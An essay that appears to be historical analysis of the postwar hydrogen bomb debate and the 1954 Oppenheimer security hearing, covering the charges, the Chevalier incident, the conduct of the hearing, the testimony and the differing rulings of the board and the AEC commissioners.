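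The rule was hardest on critics who knew the subject. Newspapers put the bomb's power at anywhere from two to a thousand times that of an atomic bomb, and a writer without clearance could print either figure with little risk. A physicist at Los Alamos could have corrected him only by breaking the order. The best arguments against a crash program, that the design might not work and that making tritium would reduce the country's plutonium production, both depended on secret facts. Opponents could still say in public that the weapon was immoral, but anyone could reply that the Soviets would build it regardless, and outsiders had no way to judge how soon either side might succeed.

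Informed supporters of the hydrogen bomb also had to keep quiet, but this was less of a disadvantage for them because Strauss, Lawrence and Teller had made their case in private to senators and commissioners, and Truman had already sided with them.

Some knowledgeable people did speak publicly. Szilard, who had no clearance to lose, based his radio warning about radioactivity on published information and estimated that about 500 tons of heavy hydrogen would be enough to kill everyone. Lilienthal, who had just left the AEC, accused the radio panel of belonging to a "cult of doom" and of giving the Russians ideas. In May, Robert Bacher, a former AEC commissioner, discussed in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science, 1950) whether the bomb could be made and whether it would add to national security. The AEC could only ask people like Bacher to stay silent, though it could order its own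 staff to do so.

### What speaking out cost

Signing the appeal does not seem to have cost any of the twelve physicists a job or a clearance. But some officials hoped to frighten scientists into silence. Fuchs had confessed in the week before Truman's announcement. *The G-Men and the H-Bomb* quotes Hoover's record of a telephone call from Strauss on February 2. Strauss thought that publicizing the case would make men in Fuchs's profession "very careful of what they say publicly". More than a month later, Strauss called again about scientists who were speaking against the program, and proposed showing Bethe part of the confession to "straighten Bethe out". Hoover did not object but doubted it would work, because he considered Bethe "basically bad".

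That July, agents searched the home of Alfred Sarant, an acquaintance of Julius Rosenberg, who was later executed for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to Moscow. They found a baby book recording a silver gift from Bethe. Bethe had given it to thank Sarant's father-in-law, a lawyer who had once helped him. An urgent message asking Hoover for permission to interview Bethe also mentioned his public statements against using the hydrogen bomb.

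The Schneirs suggest that such inquiries help explain why scientists' opposition faded so quickly. Strauss's calls are evidence that he wanted this effect, but not that he achieved it. The FBI also described Teller and Alvarez, two of the bomb's strongest supporters, as "excellent" suspects, so its spy hunt did not single out opponents. None of the reports the Schneirs saw on the scientists contained evidence of a crime.

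Bethe kept his access and later played an important part in developing the hydrogen bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe’s Interview* (1993). But when the Public Health Service asked Piel to advise one of its journals, the FBI reported him as disloyal, partly because his magazine had mocked the evidence in the Rosenberg case. He had to appeal to a loyalty board to clear his name.

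The advisers who had opposed the Super also kept their positions at first, though by some accounts Conant's opposition kept him from becoming president of the National Academy of Sciences. A few months after Truman's order, Oppenheimer offered to resign as chairman of the General Advisory Committee because he had opposed the program it would now advise. *The Oppenheimer Case*, a 1954 essay in Partisan Review, says Gordon Dean, the AEC's new chairman, refused the offer. Oppenheimer stayed on, and four years later officials used his 1949 advice as evidence against him.

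## The charges against Oppenheimer and the 1954 hearing

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but kept his clearance because the AEC retained him as a consultant. By then he had argued with powerful people about many issues besides the hydrogen bomb.

### Quarrels over bombers, air defense and secrecy

Lewis Strauss, who had pressed the AEC to build the Super, also had a personal grievance against Oppenheimer. In June 1949 Strauss had opposed sending radioactive isotopes to foreign researchers, and Oppenheimer mocked his objection at a hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Strauss left the AEC in 1950, but President Eisenhower brought him back as its chairman in 1953.

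The Air Force planned to fight the Soviet Union mainly by bombing it. Oppenheimer wanted smaller atomic weapons for use on the battlefield, and he worked with scientists who thought radar and fighter aircraft could do far more to protect American cities. Air Force officers worried that these projects would take money from the bombers. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reprints the later testimony of Major General Roscoe Wilson, who said that Soviet leaders could not risk losing their home base and that only air power could threaten it. An officer who believed this would see Oppenheimer's advice as weakening the main deterrent to war.

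Oppenheimer also wanted the government to tell the public more about the arms race. He compared the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life.

Officials who disliked these opinions could have stopped asking for his advice. But he had served on dozens of committees and panels across the government, and each agency would have had to drop him separately. Withdrawing his clearance would end nearly all of this work at once.

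### Borden's letter and Eisenhower's order

William Borden, a former aide to Senator McMahon, had run the Joint Committee's staff from 1949 until mid-1953 and had studied Oppenheimer's file for years. On November 7, 1953, he wrote to J. Edgar Hoover that, in his opinion, Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent (Borden, 1953, *William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer*).

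Some of Borden's evidence concerned Oppenheimer's life before and during the war. Oppenheimer had given money to the Communist Party every month, his wife and brother had been Communists, and he had given false information to Groves and the FBI. The rest concerned Oppenheimer's advice. Borden wrote that Oppenheimer had worked to delay the hydrogen bomb, had opposed every postwar effort to produce more atomic bomb material, and had resisted nuclear submarines and power plants. Borden concluded that Oppenheimer had probably influenced American policy "under a Soviet directive".

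Borden did not identify any secret Oppenheimer had passed or anyone who had seen him pass one. At least one of his claims about policy was wrong. At its October 1949 meeting, Oppenheimer's committee had asked the AEC to study ways of producing more bomb material. The seven other advisers at that meeting had also opposed a crash program for the Super, so if that advice showed Soviet control, Borden should have suspected all of them.

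But Hoover could not ignore the letter. A man who knew the files had accused Oppenheimer, who had access to war plans and stockpile figures. The Army had also once trusted Klaus Fuchs, who turned out to be a Soviet spy.

Historians disagree about whether Strauss was behind the letter. Linder (2020) says in *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)* that Strauss set Borden to work on it. Borden insisted that he had acted entirely on his own initiative. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Sixteen*, Strauss knew Borden's case against Oppenheimer, but Borden denied consulting anyone at the AEC. In December Borden told his successor at the Joint Committee that he could not have lived with himself until he got the matter "off [his] chest".

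The FBI sent the letter and a summary of its own file to the White House and several agencies on November 30. Three days later, Eisenhower secretly ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and national security information.

Polenberg thinks the administration feared Senator Joseph McCarthy more than it feared Oppenheimer. McCarthy had visited Hoover in May to ask how he would react to an investigation of Oppenheimer. Hoover discouraged him, and in June Strauss warned Republican Senate leaders against the idea. With Borden's letter circulating, McCarthy might soon have obtained a copy and accused Eisenhower of doing nothing. McCarthy's account in April 1954 supports Polenberg's view. He said he had held off because senior officials had assured him they would examine the matter in detail.

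The AEC commissioners voted unanimously on December 10 to begin their regular procedure. Oppenheimer was in Europe and returned a few days later knowing nothing about it. On December 21 he met Strauss and Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, who as a colonel in 1945 had forwarded Szilard's petition to Groves. They told him his clearance was suspended and showed him a draft of the charges. He could give up his contract quietly or contest the suspension at a hearing, and he had a day to decide. He answered that giving up the contract would mean agreeing that he was "not fit to serve this government".

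### Old associations and new advice

Nichols signed the final letter on December 23. Famous Trials' *Letter Outlining Charges Against Robert Oppenheimer* (1953) has the full text, nearly all of which concerns Communist associations. The accusations varied greatly in seriousness. One was that in 1938 Oppenheimer had belonged to the Western Council of the Consumers Union, which HUAC later called a Communist front. Another was that he had given the Party $150 a month until April 1942, just before he joined the bomb project.

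Nichols also cited reports that Party officials, between 1942 and 1945, had described Oppenheimer as a member who could not be active at the time. If the officials were right, a secret Communist had run Los Alamos. But they might have been boasting or guessing, and Oppenheimer consistently denied ever joining.

Several charges concerned people close to Oppenheimer. One was Jean Tatlock, a Communist to whom he had nearly become engaged in the 1930s. In *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols* (1954), he replied that her Party memberships had been "on again, off again affairs" and that he had seen her very rarely between 1939 and her death in 1944. At the hearing, the AEC's lawyer made him discuss a night he had spent with her.

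Nichols also accused Oppenheimer of bringing Communists into the project and of protesting when the Army prepared to draft one of them, Rossi Lomanitz. John Lansdale, the project's wartime security chief, testified that Ernest Lawrence had objected even more strongly. Lawrence ran the Berkeley laboratory where Lomanitz worked, and he later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb. A shortage of physicists could explain both protests.

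The charges about the hydrogen bomb took up one long paragraph near the end. Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had opposed the bomb in 1949 on moral, technical and political grounds, and had kept opposing it after Truman approved the program. He alleged that Oppenheimer had privately sent the advisers' reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against the bomb, and had persuaded other scientists not to work on it. He blamed the opposition Oppenheimer led for slowing the bomb's development.

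Nichols wrote that, "until disproved", these allegations raised questions about Oppenheimer's truthfulness, conduct and even loyalty. Oppenheimer could try to disprove that he had attended a Party meeting, but he could not deny having advised against the hydrogen bomb, because that was true. He could only try to convince the board that his reasons were honest.

### What officials had already known

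Most of the charges about associations were old. Groves knew of Oppenheimer's Communist connections when he cleared him in July 1943. In 1947 the AEC's five commissioners, including Strauss, reviewed the FBI's material and unanimously cleared him again. Lilienthal testified that only the Chevalier incident, a wartime approach on behalf of the Soviet consulate, had gravely concerned him. He had put it aside because Groves and Lansdale had examined it at the time and kept Oppenheimer in his job.

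Gordon Dean, who followed Lilienthal as chairman, went through the file in 1950. He began reading with doubts and finished with none about Oppenheimer's loyalty. Walter Whitman, chairman of the Defense Department's Research and Development Board, reviewed the file in 1953 and recommended that Oppenheimer remain a consultant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Special Oppenheimer Issue* (1954) cites Whitman's testimony that, as far as he could remember, the file had contained everything in Nichols's letter except the hydrogen bomb charge.

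If Whitman remembered correctly, the only new accusation concerned Oppenheimer's policy advice. Eisenhower's order of April 1953 had also raised the standard, requiring officials to be surer of an employee than Truman's order had.

The majority on the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) answered that no board had ever used sworn testimony to weigh the older information, and that the hearing had established as fact many things that were previously only allegations. Both points were true and could justify reconsidering Oppenheimer after the hearing. But they don't explain why the AEC brought the case when it did, since the sworn testimony came later.

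### The Chevalier incident

Late in 1942 or early in 1943, Peter Ivanov of the Soviet consulate in San Francisco asked George Eltenton, a British scientist at Shell, to help him learn about the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory's secret work. Eltenton turned to Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature at Berkeley and was a close friend of Oppenheimer's.

The Chevaliers came to dinner at the Oppenheimers' that winter. Chevalier followed Oppenheimer into the kitchen and told him that Eltenton had a way to get information to the consulate. Oppenheimer refused and, by his own account, called the idea treasonous. Chevalier later said he had only been reporting Eltenton's request, but years afterward his wife said he had favored sharing the information. Nichols accepted in his letter that Chevalier told Eltenton there was no chance of getting the information.

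Oppenheimer waited about eight months to mention this to security officers. He then gave several accounts:

- On August 26, 1943, he told Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, that Eltenton was seeking information for the Soviets. He said that an intermediary had approached three people on the project, who were troubled and had discussed it with him. He did not say that anyone had approached him, and he refused to name the intermediary. Pash secretly recorded the interview.
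- In December 1943 Groves ordered him to identify the intermediary, and he named Chevalier.
- In September 1946 he told the FBI that he had made up the story of several approaches. Chevalier had approached only him. Breaking Energy, an energy news site, quotes him as calling the earlier version a "complicated cock-and-bull story".
- At the 1954 hearing he repeated under oath that he had lied to Pash. He said he wished he could explain better why he had "falsified and fabricated".

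Oppenheimer admitted that he had invented the three contacts and hidden his own part. He had truthfully volunteered Eltenton's name and the link to the consulate. The AEC later quoted him as swearing that he had told Pash "a whole fabrication and tissue of lies". The AEC's lawyer had supplied that phrase and asked whether it was a fair description, and Oppenheimer agreed.

The commissioners who ruled against Oppenheimer said they still could not tell whether his 1943 account or his 1954 account was true. Either he had made false statements to a federal officer in 1943 or he had committed perjury in 1954.

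According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Seventeen*, Lansdale told FBI officials in December 1943 that Oppenheimer's brother Frank was involved. By 1953, even the Bureau's expert on wartime espionage at Berkeley could not explain why its summary mentioned Frank. This uncertainty may be why Nichols (1953), in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer*, wrote that Chevalier had approached Oppenheimer "either directly or through your brother". Oppenheimer might have been protecting Frank as well as his friend Chevalier, but that would not have made the three contacts real.

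This was the strongest part of the government's case. A Soviet official had tried to reach the bomb project, and its most important scientist sent investigators looking for people who did not exist. Oppenheimer admitted at the hearing that withholding Chevalier's name had impeded their work. Groves knew during the war that Oppenheimer had refused to give the name, but he attributed it to a schoolboy's feeling that it was wicked to tell on a friend, and kept him at Los Alamos.

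The commissioners of 1947 could not have known that Oppenheimer's friendship with Chevalier would continue. Chevalier stayed with Oppenheimer for several days in 1950. In December 1953, the month Eisenhower cut off Oppenheimer's access, Oppenheimer saw Chevalier twice in Paris and let him use his name in dealings with the American embassy there. Because Oppenheimer had once lied to protect Chevalier, continuing the friendship was an obvious risk, although nobody showed that they had discussed secrets.

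### How the board ran the hearing

The hearing took place in Washington from April 12 to May 6, 1954. Gordon Gray, president of the University of North Carolina and a former Secretary of the Army, chaired the board. The other members were Thomas Morgan, a former president of the Sperry Corporation, and Ward Evans, a chemistry professor at Northwestern University.

Oppenheimer had protections that many federal employees lacked. He received detailed charges and three extensions of time to answer them. He had four lawyers, led by Lloyd Garrison, who could call as many witnesses as they liked and cross-examine everyone who testified against him. The AEC's majority cited these rights when it called the hearing just.

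The AEC hired Roger Robb, an experienced trial lawyer, who questioned Oppenheimer and his witnesses as a prosecutor would, although Gray said that the proceeding was an inquiry and not a trial. Before the hearing began, the board members spent a week reading the FBI's files with Robb's help and without Garrison present. They read years of unsworn accusations before hearing Oppenheimer's defense. Garrison could cross-examine witnesses but not the informants whose reports the board had read in private.

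| | Robb, for the AEC | Garrison, for Oppenheimer |
|---|---|---|
| FBI files | Read them and guided the board through them | Could not read them |
| Secret testimony | Could stay for it | Had to leave the room |
| Transcripts of the 1943 interviews | Had them in advance | Learned what they contained when Robb used them |
| Names of opposing witnesses | Knew whom Garrison planned to call | Did not get Robb's list |
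| The other side's private discussions | Strauss received FBI reports on them | Had no comparable source |

Garrison was partly responsible for one of these disadvantages, because he at first decided against seeking a security clearance. When he changed his mind, the AEC did not grant him one in time. Some of the testimony was in fact secret, and the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts* include six separate volumes of it. But rules about atomic secrets do not explain why Robb refused to name his witnesses in advance.

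The surveillance is harder to defend. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and tracked his mail before, during and after the hearing. Linder says that agents also bugged the office of his lawyer, Garrison, and that Strauss received summaries of what the two men said. Strauss did not need to know how Oppenheimer planned to defend himself in order to protect secrets, even if he could have argued that a suspected spy needed watching. His access to those plans was especially troubling because he would later vote on the case.

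A criminal trial judge who had spent a week reading the police file with the prosecutor would have had to step aside. An inquiry has more freedom to study documents in advance, but its investigators can then show the witness the same documents and ask him to explain them. Robb instead asked Oppenheimer what he remembered, then confronted him with records that his lawyers had not seen.

Robb did this with the Pash interview, which was more than ten years old. On another day he asked whether the passages he was reading had refreshed Oppenheimer's memory, and Oppenheimer replied that "on the whole it is confused by it". The lawyers also argued at length about whether the transcript of one 1943 interview matched the recording.

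Robb used another document to challenge Oppenheimer's account of the advisers' meeting in October 1949. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints part of the exchange. Oppenheimer said that everyone on the committee had opposed an all-out hydrogen bomb program except the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who was in Sweden. He said that nobody had been in communication with Seaborg. Robb then produced a letter from Oppenheimer's own files, which Seaborg had written two weeks before the meeting. In it, Seaborg said he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should not make it.

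Oppenheimer may have forgotten Seaborg's hesitant letter after more than four years. But he admitted receiving it before the meeting, and he had not mentioned Seaborg's view in the committee's report, though the commissioners deciding on the bomb would have wanted to know it.

The old records also exposed a lie that faded memory could not explain. In 1943 Oppenheimer had asked Lansdale what Rudy Lambert, a Communist Party official, looked like. Under oath in 1954, he described Lambert in detail and admitted meeting him at least half a dozen times before that conversation. Robb's methods were unfair, but some of what they revealed was true and relevant.

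### The testimony

Forty witnesses testified, 32 for Oppenheimer and eight for the AEC. By the Federation of American Scientists' count, 36 of the 38 witnesses other than Oppenheimer and his wife said he was loyal. Of the remaining two, one was not asked and the other, Borden, directly accused him of disloyalty. The Federation's newsletter also cited a summary in which 30 witnesses thought he was not a security risk, five thought he was, and three did not address the question directly. These totals are a biased sample of opinion because Garrison chose most of the witnesses.

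Groves's testimony helped both sides. He said that Oppenheimer had done a "magnificent" job and that he would be amazed if Oppenheimer ever committed a disloyal act. But when Robb asked whether he would clear Oppenheimer in 1954, Groves read the Atomic Energy Act and said he would not. He thought the Act barred anyone who might reasonably be a danger, even if the chance was only 5 or 10 percent, regardless of past service. In 1947, by contrast, Lilienthal had weighed Oppenheimer's value against his old associations and concluded that he was an asset to national security.

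Groves had not applied his own test during the war. In Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he explains that removing a man already in the project could be dangerous because it might drive him "over to the other side". He had reasoned in much the same way about Szilard.

James Conant answered Borden's theory by saying that if sympathy for the Soviet Union had led Oppenheimer to oppose the hydrogen bomb, it should have influenced his other advice too. Conant, who had worked with him for years, listed decisions in which Oppenheimer had taken positions harmful to Soviet interests. A clever agent might have given some anti-Soviet advice as cover, but by that reasoning no record of advice could have cleared Oppenheimer.

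Bethe's testimony addressed the charge that Oppenheimer had talked scientists out of working on the bomb. In 1949, Bethe had declined Teller's invitation to join the project. He testified that Oppenheimer had not pressed him either way, and that conversations with other physicists had persuaded him to decline. Robb ended his cross-examination by asking which division at Los Alamos Klaus Fuchs had belonged to, and Bethe had to answer that it was his own. The exchange reminded the board that respected scientists had failed to notice a spy, though it had no bearing on Oppenheimer's conduct.

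The Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that Oppenheimer had influenced other scientists' views on the hydrogen bomb. He said that Rabi and three other colleagues had first supported the effort to build it and then changed their minds "quite drastically". In the official transcript, which The Black Vault hosts online, Robb asked whether they had talked to Oppenheimer in the meantime, and Alvarez said he was sure they had. When one of Oppenheimer's lawyers asked whether they had also talked to many other people, Alvarez agreed, so his testimony showed only that Oppenheimer could have changed their minds.

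Rabi thought the AEC should never have suspended the clearance. Oppenheimer was only a consultant, he said, and "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". He reminded the board that Oppenheimer had helped give the country the atomic bomb, and asked, "what more do you want, mermaids?" Officials who simply distrusted Oppenheimer's advice could have stopped consulting him, but that would not have been enough if they believed Borden's charge that he was a spy.

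Vannevar Bush criticized the board itself. He said that Nichols's letter could be read as putting a man on trial for his opinions, and that the board should not have proceeded on it. Ptak (2010) quotes Bush's complaint that Oppenheimer was "being pilloried because he had strong opinions, and had the temerity to express them". Bush told the board members that no board should ever consider such a question, and that if they wanted to try that case, they could try him as well.

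The Air Force witnesses treated Oppenheimer's opinions as part of the evidence. Wilson said Oppenheimer had opposed some of the equipment the Air Force wanted for detecting Soviet atomic tests. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, this and other advice led Wilson to report to the Director of Intelligence "a pattern of action that was simply not helpful to national defense". Wilson may have been right about the equipment, but by going to an intelligence officer he treated a disagreement between advisers as a possible security threat.

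David Griggs, a geophysicist who had been the Air Force's chief scientist, described a group called "ZORC", after the initials of Jerrold Zacharias, Oppenheimer, Rabi and Charles Lauritsen. He believed they were working to shift the country from strategic bombing to air defense. The name made scientists who shared an opinion sound like conspirators. Griggs's memory was also unreliable. He said Lee DuBridge had served on a panel whose conclusions Griggs disliked, but learned during questioning that DuBridge had not been a member.

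Teller did the most damage because he knew Oppenheimer well and said he believed him loyal. He called Oppenheimer's actions confused and complicated, and said he would like to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". When Gray asked about clearance, Teller said he saw no reason to deny it if the question was whether Oppenheimer intended harm. But if it was "a question of wisdom and judgment, as demonstrated by actions since 1945", he said, it would be wiser not to grant it.

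Teller had disagreed with Oppenheimer's advice on weapons for most of that period, so he was judging Oppenheimer by nearly the same standard Bush had objected to five days earlier. A president is entitled to prefer Teller's advice, but the clearance board had to decide whether secrets would be safe with Oppenheimer, and bad advice about which bomb to build does not make someone more likely to give secrets away. Oppenheimer's lies about Chevalier were better evidence of that risk, but Teller did not rely on them.

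### Publishing the testimony

Gray had told the witnesses that the AEC would not release their testimony on its own initiative. On June 15, two weeks before the commissioners ruled, the AEC published 992 pages of it with the secret passages removed. The AEC said that Oppenheimer's lawyers had already released some of the documents. Strauss had also learned from FBI wiretaps that the lawyers were considering releasing excerpts from the transcript.

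Representative Carl Hinshaw gave another reason, saying that the AEC decided to publish only after Commissioner Eugene Zuckert lost a summary of the hearing on a train on June 11. The summary turned up two days later at the lost-and-found department in Boston. Unnamed sources told a news agency that the loss and the decision to publish were unrelated.

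## The rulings on Oppenheimer and later judgments of them

Officials ruled on Oppenheimer's clearance three times in about a month. The Gray Board sent its report to Nichols on May 27, 1954, and Nichols made his own recommendation on June 12. On June 28 the five AEC commissioners voted 4 to 1 against Oppenheimer, two days before his consulting contract was due to run out.

The Atomic Energy Commission announced the result the next day. Lewis Strauss, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell signed the majority opinion. Thomas Murray also ruled against Oppenheimer but disagreed with them about what he had done wrong. Henry Smyth, a physicist, dissented.

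| Who ruled | Loyalty | Hydrogen bomb advice | Truthfulness | Associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and Morgan (against) | Loyal | His lack of enthusiasm counted against him | "Less than candid" with the board | Showed serious disregard for security |
| Evans (for) | Loyal | Did not hinder the bomb | One real lie, long known | Known in 1947, and fewer since |
| Nichols (against) | No direct evidence of disloyalty | No sinister motive; relevant only to his truthfulness | Probably still lying about Chevalier | Continued after the war |
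| AEC majority (against) | Made no finding of disloyalty | Entitled to his opinion | Six examples of defects in "character" | Beyond the limits of prudence |
| Murray (against) | Disloyal, because he disregarded security rules | Mistaken, but no reason to deny clearance | Obstructed security officers with false stories | Broke the rules even if innocent |
| Smyth (for) | "Completely loyal" | Record "untarnished" | One inexcusable lie; other contradictions minor | Occasional and harmless |

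Party politics does not explain how the board split. Time pointed out that its two Democrats opposed Oppenheimer and its one Republican supported him.

### The board's complaint about enthusiasm

Gray and Morgan wrote that Oppenheimer was a loyal citizen, and that if loyalty had been the only question, they would have seen no danger in restoring his clearance. In their report, which Polenberg reprints, they also credited him with "an unusual ability to keep to himself vital secrets". They found that after Truman approved the hydrogen bomb program, Oppenheimer had not openly opposed it or refused to cooperate. Of the 24 other charges, they judged 20 to be true or substantially true.

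They then gave four reasons for refusing to clear him:

- His continuing conduct and associations showed a serious disregard for the security system.
- He was susceptible to influence in a way that could harm the country's security.
- His conduct in the hydrogen bomb program was disturbing enough to raise a doubt about giving him a part in future defense work.
- He had been less than candid in several parts of his testimony.

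Three of these reasons are compatible with finding him loyal, since Eisenhower's order let officials treat a loyal person as a security risk. Time's *A Matter of Character* quotes the majority's conclusion that the evidence left "reasonable doubts", which a loyal man could raise by lying to investigators.

Gray and Morgan made a different complaint about the hydrogen bomb. They argued that if Oppenheimer had supported the program enthusiastically, before or after Truman's decision, work would have gone ahead with "considerably more vigor" and might have succeeded sooner. They wrote that, whatever his motives, he had affected the country's security interests. In another passage that Time printed, they worried that he had used his influence in matters where his convictions did not necessarily reflect technical judgment or protect the country's "strongest offensive military interests".

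A clearance exists to protect secrets, but in these passages Gray and Morgan used "security" to mean military strength. By that definition, an adviser who kept every secret could still become a security risk by arguing against a useful weapon or persuading the government to build a useless one. Gray and Morgan also had little basis for saying that Oppenheimer's enthusiasm would have produced a bomb sooner, because nobody had a workable design until 1951. More physicists might have found one earlier, or they might have spent longer on the design that failed.

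Gray and Morgan insisted that nobody should be tried for expressing an opinion. But they had already found that Oppenheimer cooperated once Truman had decided, so they were left judging his attitude. That finding weakened any defense that they were judging the behavior of a powerful adviser whose lead other scientists followed. In a letter of June 1, Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a later board might weigh "the degree of his enthusiasm for some official program". Garrison gave the letter, the report and Evans's dissent to the New York Times, so his objection was public before the commissioners voted.

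Evans thought the AEC was punishing Oppenheimer for things it had already known when it cleared him in 1947. He considered Oppenheimer less of a risk in 1954 than in 1947, and called the refusal to clear him "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country". His argument was a good answer to the charges about the 1930s but a weaker one on Chevalier, because that friendship had continued after 1947.

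### How Nichols and the commissioners changed the grounds

Nichols dropped the complaint about enthusiasm. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an online history with the same title as Polenberg's book, quotes his memorandum to the commissioners at length. In one heading, Nichols stated that his finding did not rest on Oppenheimer's opinions. Although he had signed the letter accusing Oppenheimer of slowing work on the hydrogen bomb, he now wrote that he saw no sinister motive in Oppenheimer's attitude to it and had considered the testimony on the subject only as evidence of whether Oppenheimer told the truth.

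Nichols put more weight on the Chevalier incident. Oppenheimer said he had invented the story of three approaches that he told Colonel Pash in 1943, but Nichols thought that story was probably true and the later version false. The 1943 story made Chevalier look like part of a spy ring, and Nichols asked why anyone would invent such a thing to protect an innocent friend. He also noted that Oppenheimer did not give the FBI his final version until 1946, shortly after learning from Chevalier what Chevalier had told them.

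The timing is suspicious, but Oppenheimer testified that he had admitted to Groves in December 1943 that the three approaches were a "cock and bull story". If so, he had changed his account well before he compared accounts with Chevalier, though the evidence for this is largely his own word. People under pressure do tell lies that make things worse for them. Nichols showed only that the 1943 story might have been true, though he claimed more.

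Nichols also argued that the country could do without Oppenheimer. The AEC had used his services on only six days since he left the General Advisory Committee, and Nichols thought his scientific value had fallen, partly because of a "loss of scientific objectivity" as he turned to political matters. Nichols thus still held Oppenheimer's policy work against him, but as a reason to consider him dispensable rather than dangerous. Oppenheimer's lawyers first read Nichols's memorandum after the commissioners had voted.

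In its majority opinion, the Atomic Energy Commission said that neither the commissioners' deliberations nor "the review of the Gray Board" had attached importance to Oppenheimer's opinions in the 1949 debate. If that phrase referred to the board's own review, the statement was wrong, because Gray and Morgan had faulted him for lacking enthusiasm even in the period before Truman's decision.

The majority based its finding on character on six examples. Three were the Chevalier story, the false answer about the Communist official Rudy Lambert, and the letter from Glenn Seaborg that Oppenheimer had left out of the advisers' report. The others concerned three of Oppenheimer's former students:

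- Oppenheimer testified that he would not have supported Rossi Lomanitz's return to the project in October 1943 if he had known that Lomanitz was an active Communist or had revealed information about the work. Yet he had told Army officers that August and September that he knew Lomanitz had talked about the project and was a Party member.
- In 1950 he told the FBI that he had not known the physicist Joseph Weinberg was a Communist until it became public. In September 1943 he had told Lansdale that Weinberg was one.
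- In 1949 he testified to HUAC in private about Bernard Peters's Communist past. After a newspaper printed a summary, he wrote to the paper, and the commissioners thought the letter contradicted his testimony.

The majority objected that Oppenheimer had continued to see Communists and former Communists, above all Chevalier. It did not treat his prewar associations as decisive.

Zuckert added that no single item would have persuaded him and that he had based his vote on the combination. In his separate statement, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published with the opinion, he said the evidence did not justify accusing Oppenheimer of disloyalty. He had also considered letting the contract expire, but rejected the idea because other agencies relied on the AEC's clearance when they consulted Oppenheimer, and one committee had just written that it would need his advice for a new study.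 Los Alamos was still sending him detailed reports on its weapons.

Zuckert and Nichols both described the situation accurately. The AEC hardly used Oppenheimer, but the rest of the government still wanted his advice. Ending his clearance was therefore more useful than ending his contract to anyone who distrusted that advice. That demand was also a fair reason for caution, because few people had access to as many secrets as he did.

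Campbell reviewed the case like an appeals judge. He thought the Atomic Energy Commission should uphold a security board and the general manager unless someone produced new evidence or showed that they had broken the rules. He called Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb irrelevant and said he had relied on other evidence. But the hydrogen bomb was one of the four grounds Gray and Morgan gave for their recommendation, and Campbell upheld it without asking whether they would have made it on the other three alone.

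### Smyth and Murray on what a clearance protects

In a dissent that the Atomic Energy Commission published with the other opinions, Smyth argued that the commission had to decide only whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, deliberately or by accident. He wrote that character and associations mattered only as evidence on that point. Agents had followed Oppenheimer, checked his mail and listened to his calls for much of the previous eleven years. Smyth found no sign in the record that Oppenheimer had ever given a secret away.

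The majority thought a person could be denied clearance for failing on any one of character, associations or loyalty. The Atomic Energy Act gives Smyth's position some support, because it required the AEC to decide whether a person's access would endanger the country. The majority could reply that officials cannot foresee a leak and have to judge people by how well they have followed the rules so far.

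Smyth then answered the six examples. He said the charges about Lambert and Weinberg depended on a garbled transcript. In his 1943 letter supporting Lomanitz, Oppenheimer had warned that he could not endorse the request "in an absolute way", and the letter went to Lansdale, who already knew about Lomanitz's politics and indiscretion. In the letter about Peters, Oppenheimer defended a scientist's right to keep a teaching job despite his political views, and he sent a copy to the congressional committee.

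Smyth could not see why Oppenheimer would hide Seaborg's letter and then hand it to the AEC with his files. When the advisers reviewed their hydrogen bomb recommendation in December 1949, Seaborg raised no objection.

The majority had also claimed that Oppenheimer obstructed officials in other cases. Smyth searched the record and found only one. In 1950 Oppenheimer had declined to answer the FBI's questions about Jean Tatlock and another friend, Thomas Addis, because both were dead and could not defend themselves.

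Smyth was least convincing about Lambert. A poor transcript excuses Oppenheimer for asking what Lambert looked like only if the typist got the question wrong. Smyth was more convincing in disputing Zuckert's belief that the examples added up to evidence of dishonesty. Several of them came from comparing 1943 transcripts with what Oppenheimer remembered years later, often under Robb's surprise questioning. A faulty memory or transcript could produce several contradictions at once, so they are not independent signs of dishonesty.

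He called the Chevalier story inexcusable but thought Oppenheimer was unlikely to do anything similar again, because nothing like it had happened in eleven years.

Murray agreed with Smyth that Oppenheimer's hydrogen bomb advice was no reason to refuse him a clearance. He thought the advice had been wrong and might have harmed the country. But in the opinion the Atomic Energy Commission published for him, he called it "unwise, unjust, and dangerous" to use errors of judgment as evidence against a man's loyalty. He defended Oppenheimer's right to raise moral objections and rejected the board's test, writing, "Government cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm for any particular program or policy".

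Murray nonetheless ruled more harshly than anyone else. He traced the word "loyal" to the Latin for "according to the law" and concluded that people with access to atomic secrets showed loyalty by obeying the security rules, which restricted their choice of friends. He called Oppenheimer disloyal because Oppenheimer had broken those rules by seeing Communists, "however innocent" the meetings were, and had misled the officials who enforced them.

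Zuckert looked at the same conduct and said it did not show disloyalty. He and Murray reached different conclusions because of how Murray defined disloyalty. Under Murray's definition, no amount of dissent counts as disloyalty, but an adviser has very little protection in his private life. Murray did not cite a regulation forbidding Oppenheimer to have dinner with Chevalier, and an official using Murray's definition could prove a man disloyal without showing that he had ever wished the country harm.

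### Why the case began and why he lost it

Many of Oppenheimer's defenders believed that officials had punished him for his opinions and used his character as a pretext. The Partisan Review essay *The Oppenheimer Case* argued in 1954, for example, that his quarrel with the hydrogen bomb's supporters was the reason anyone reexamined his Communist past.

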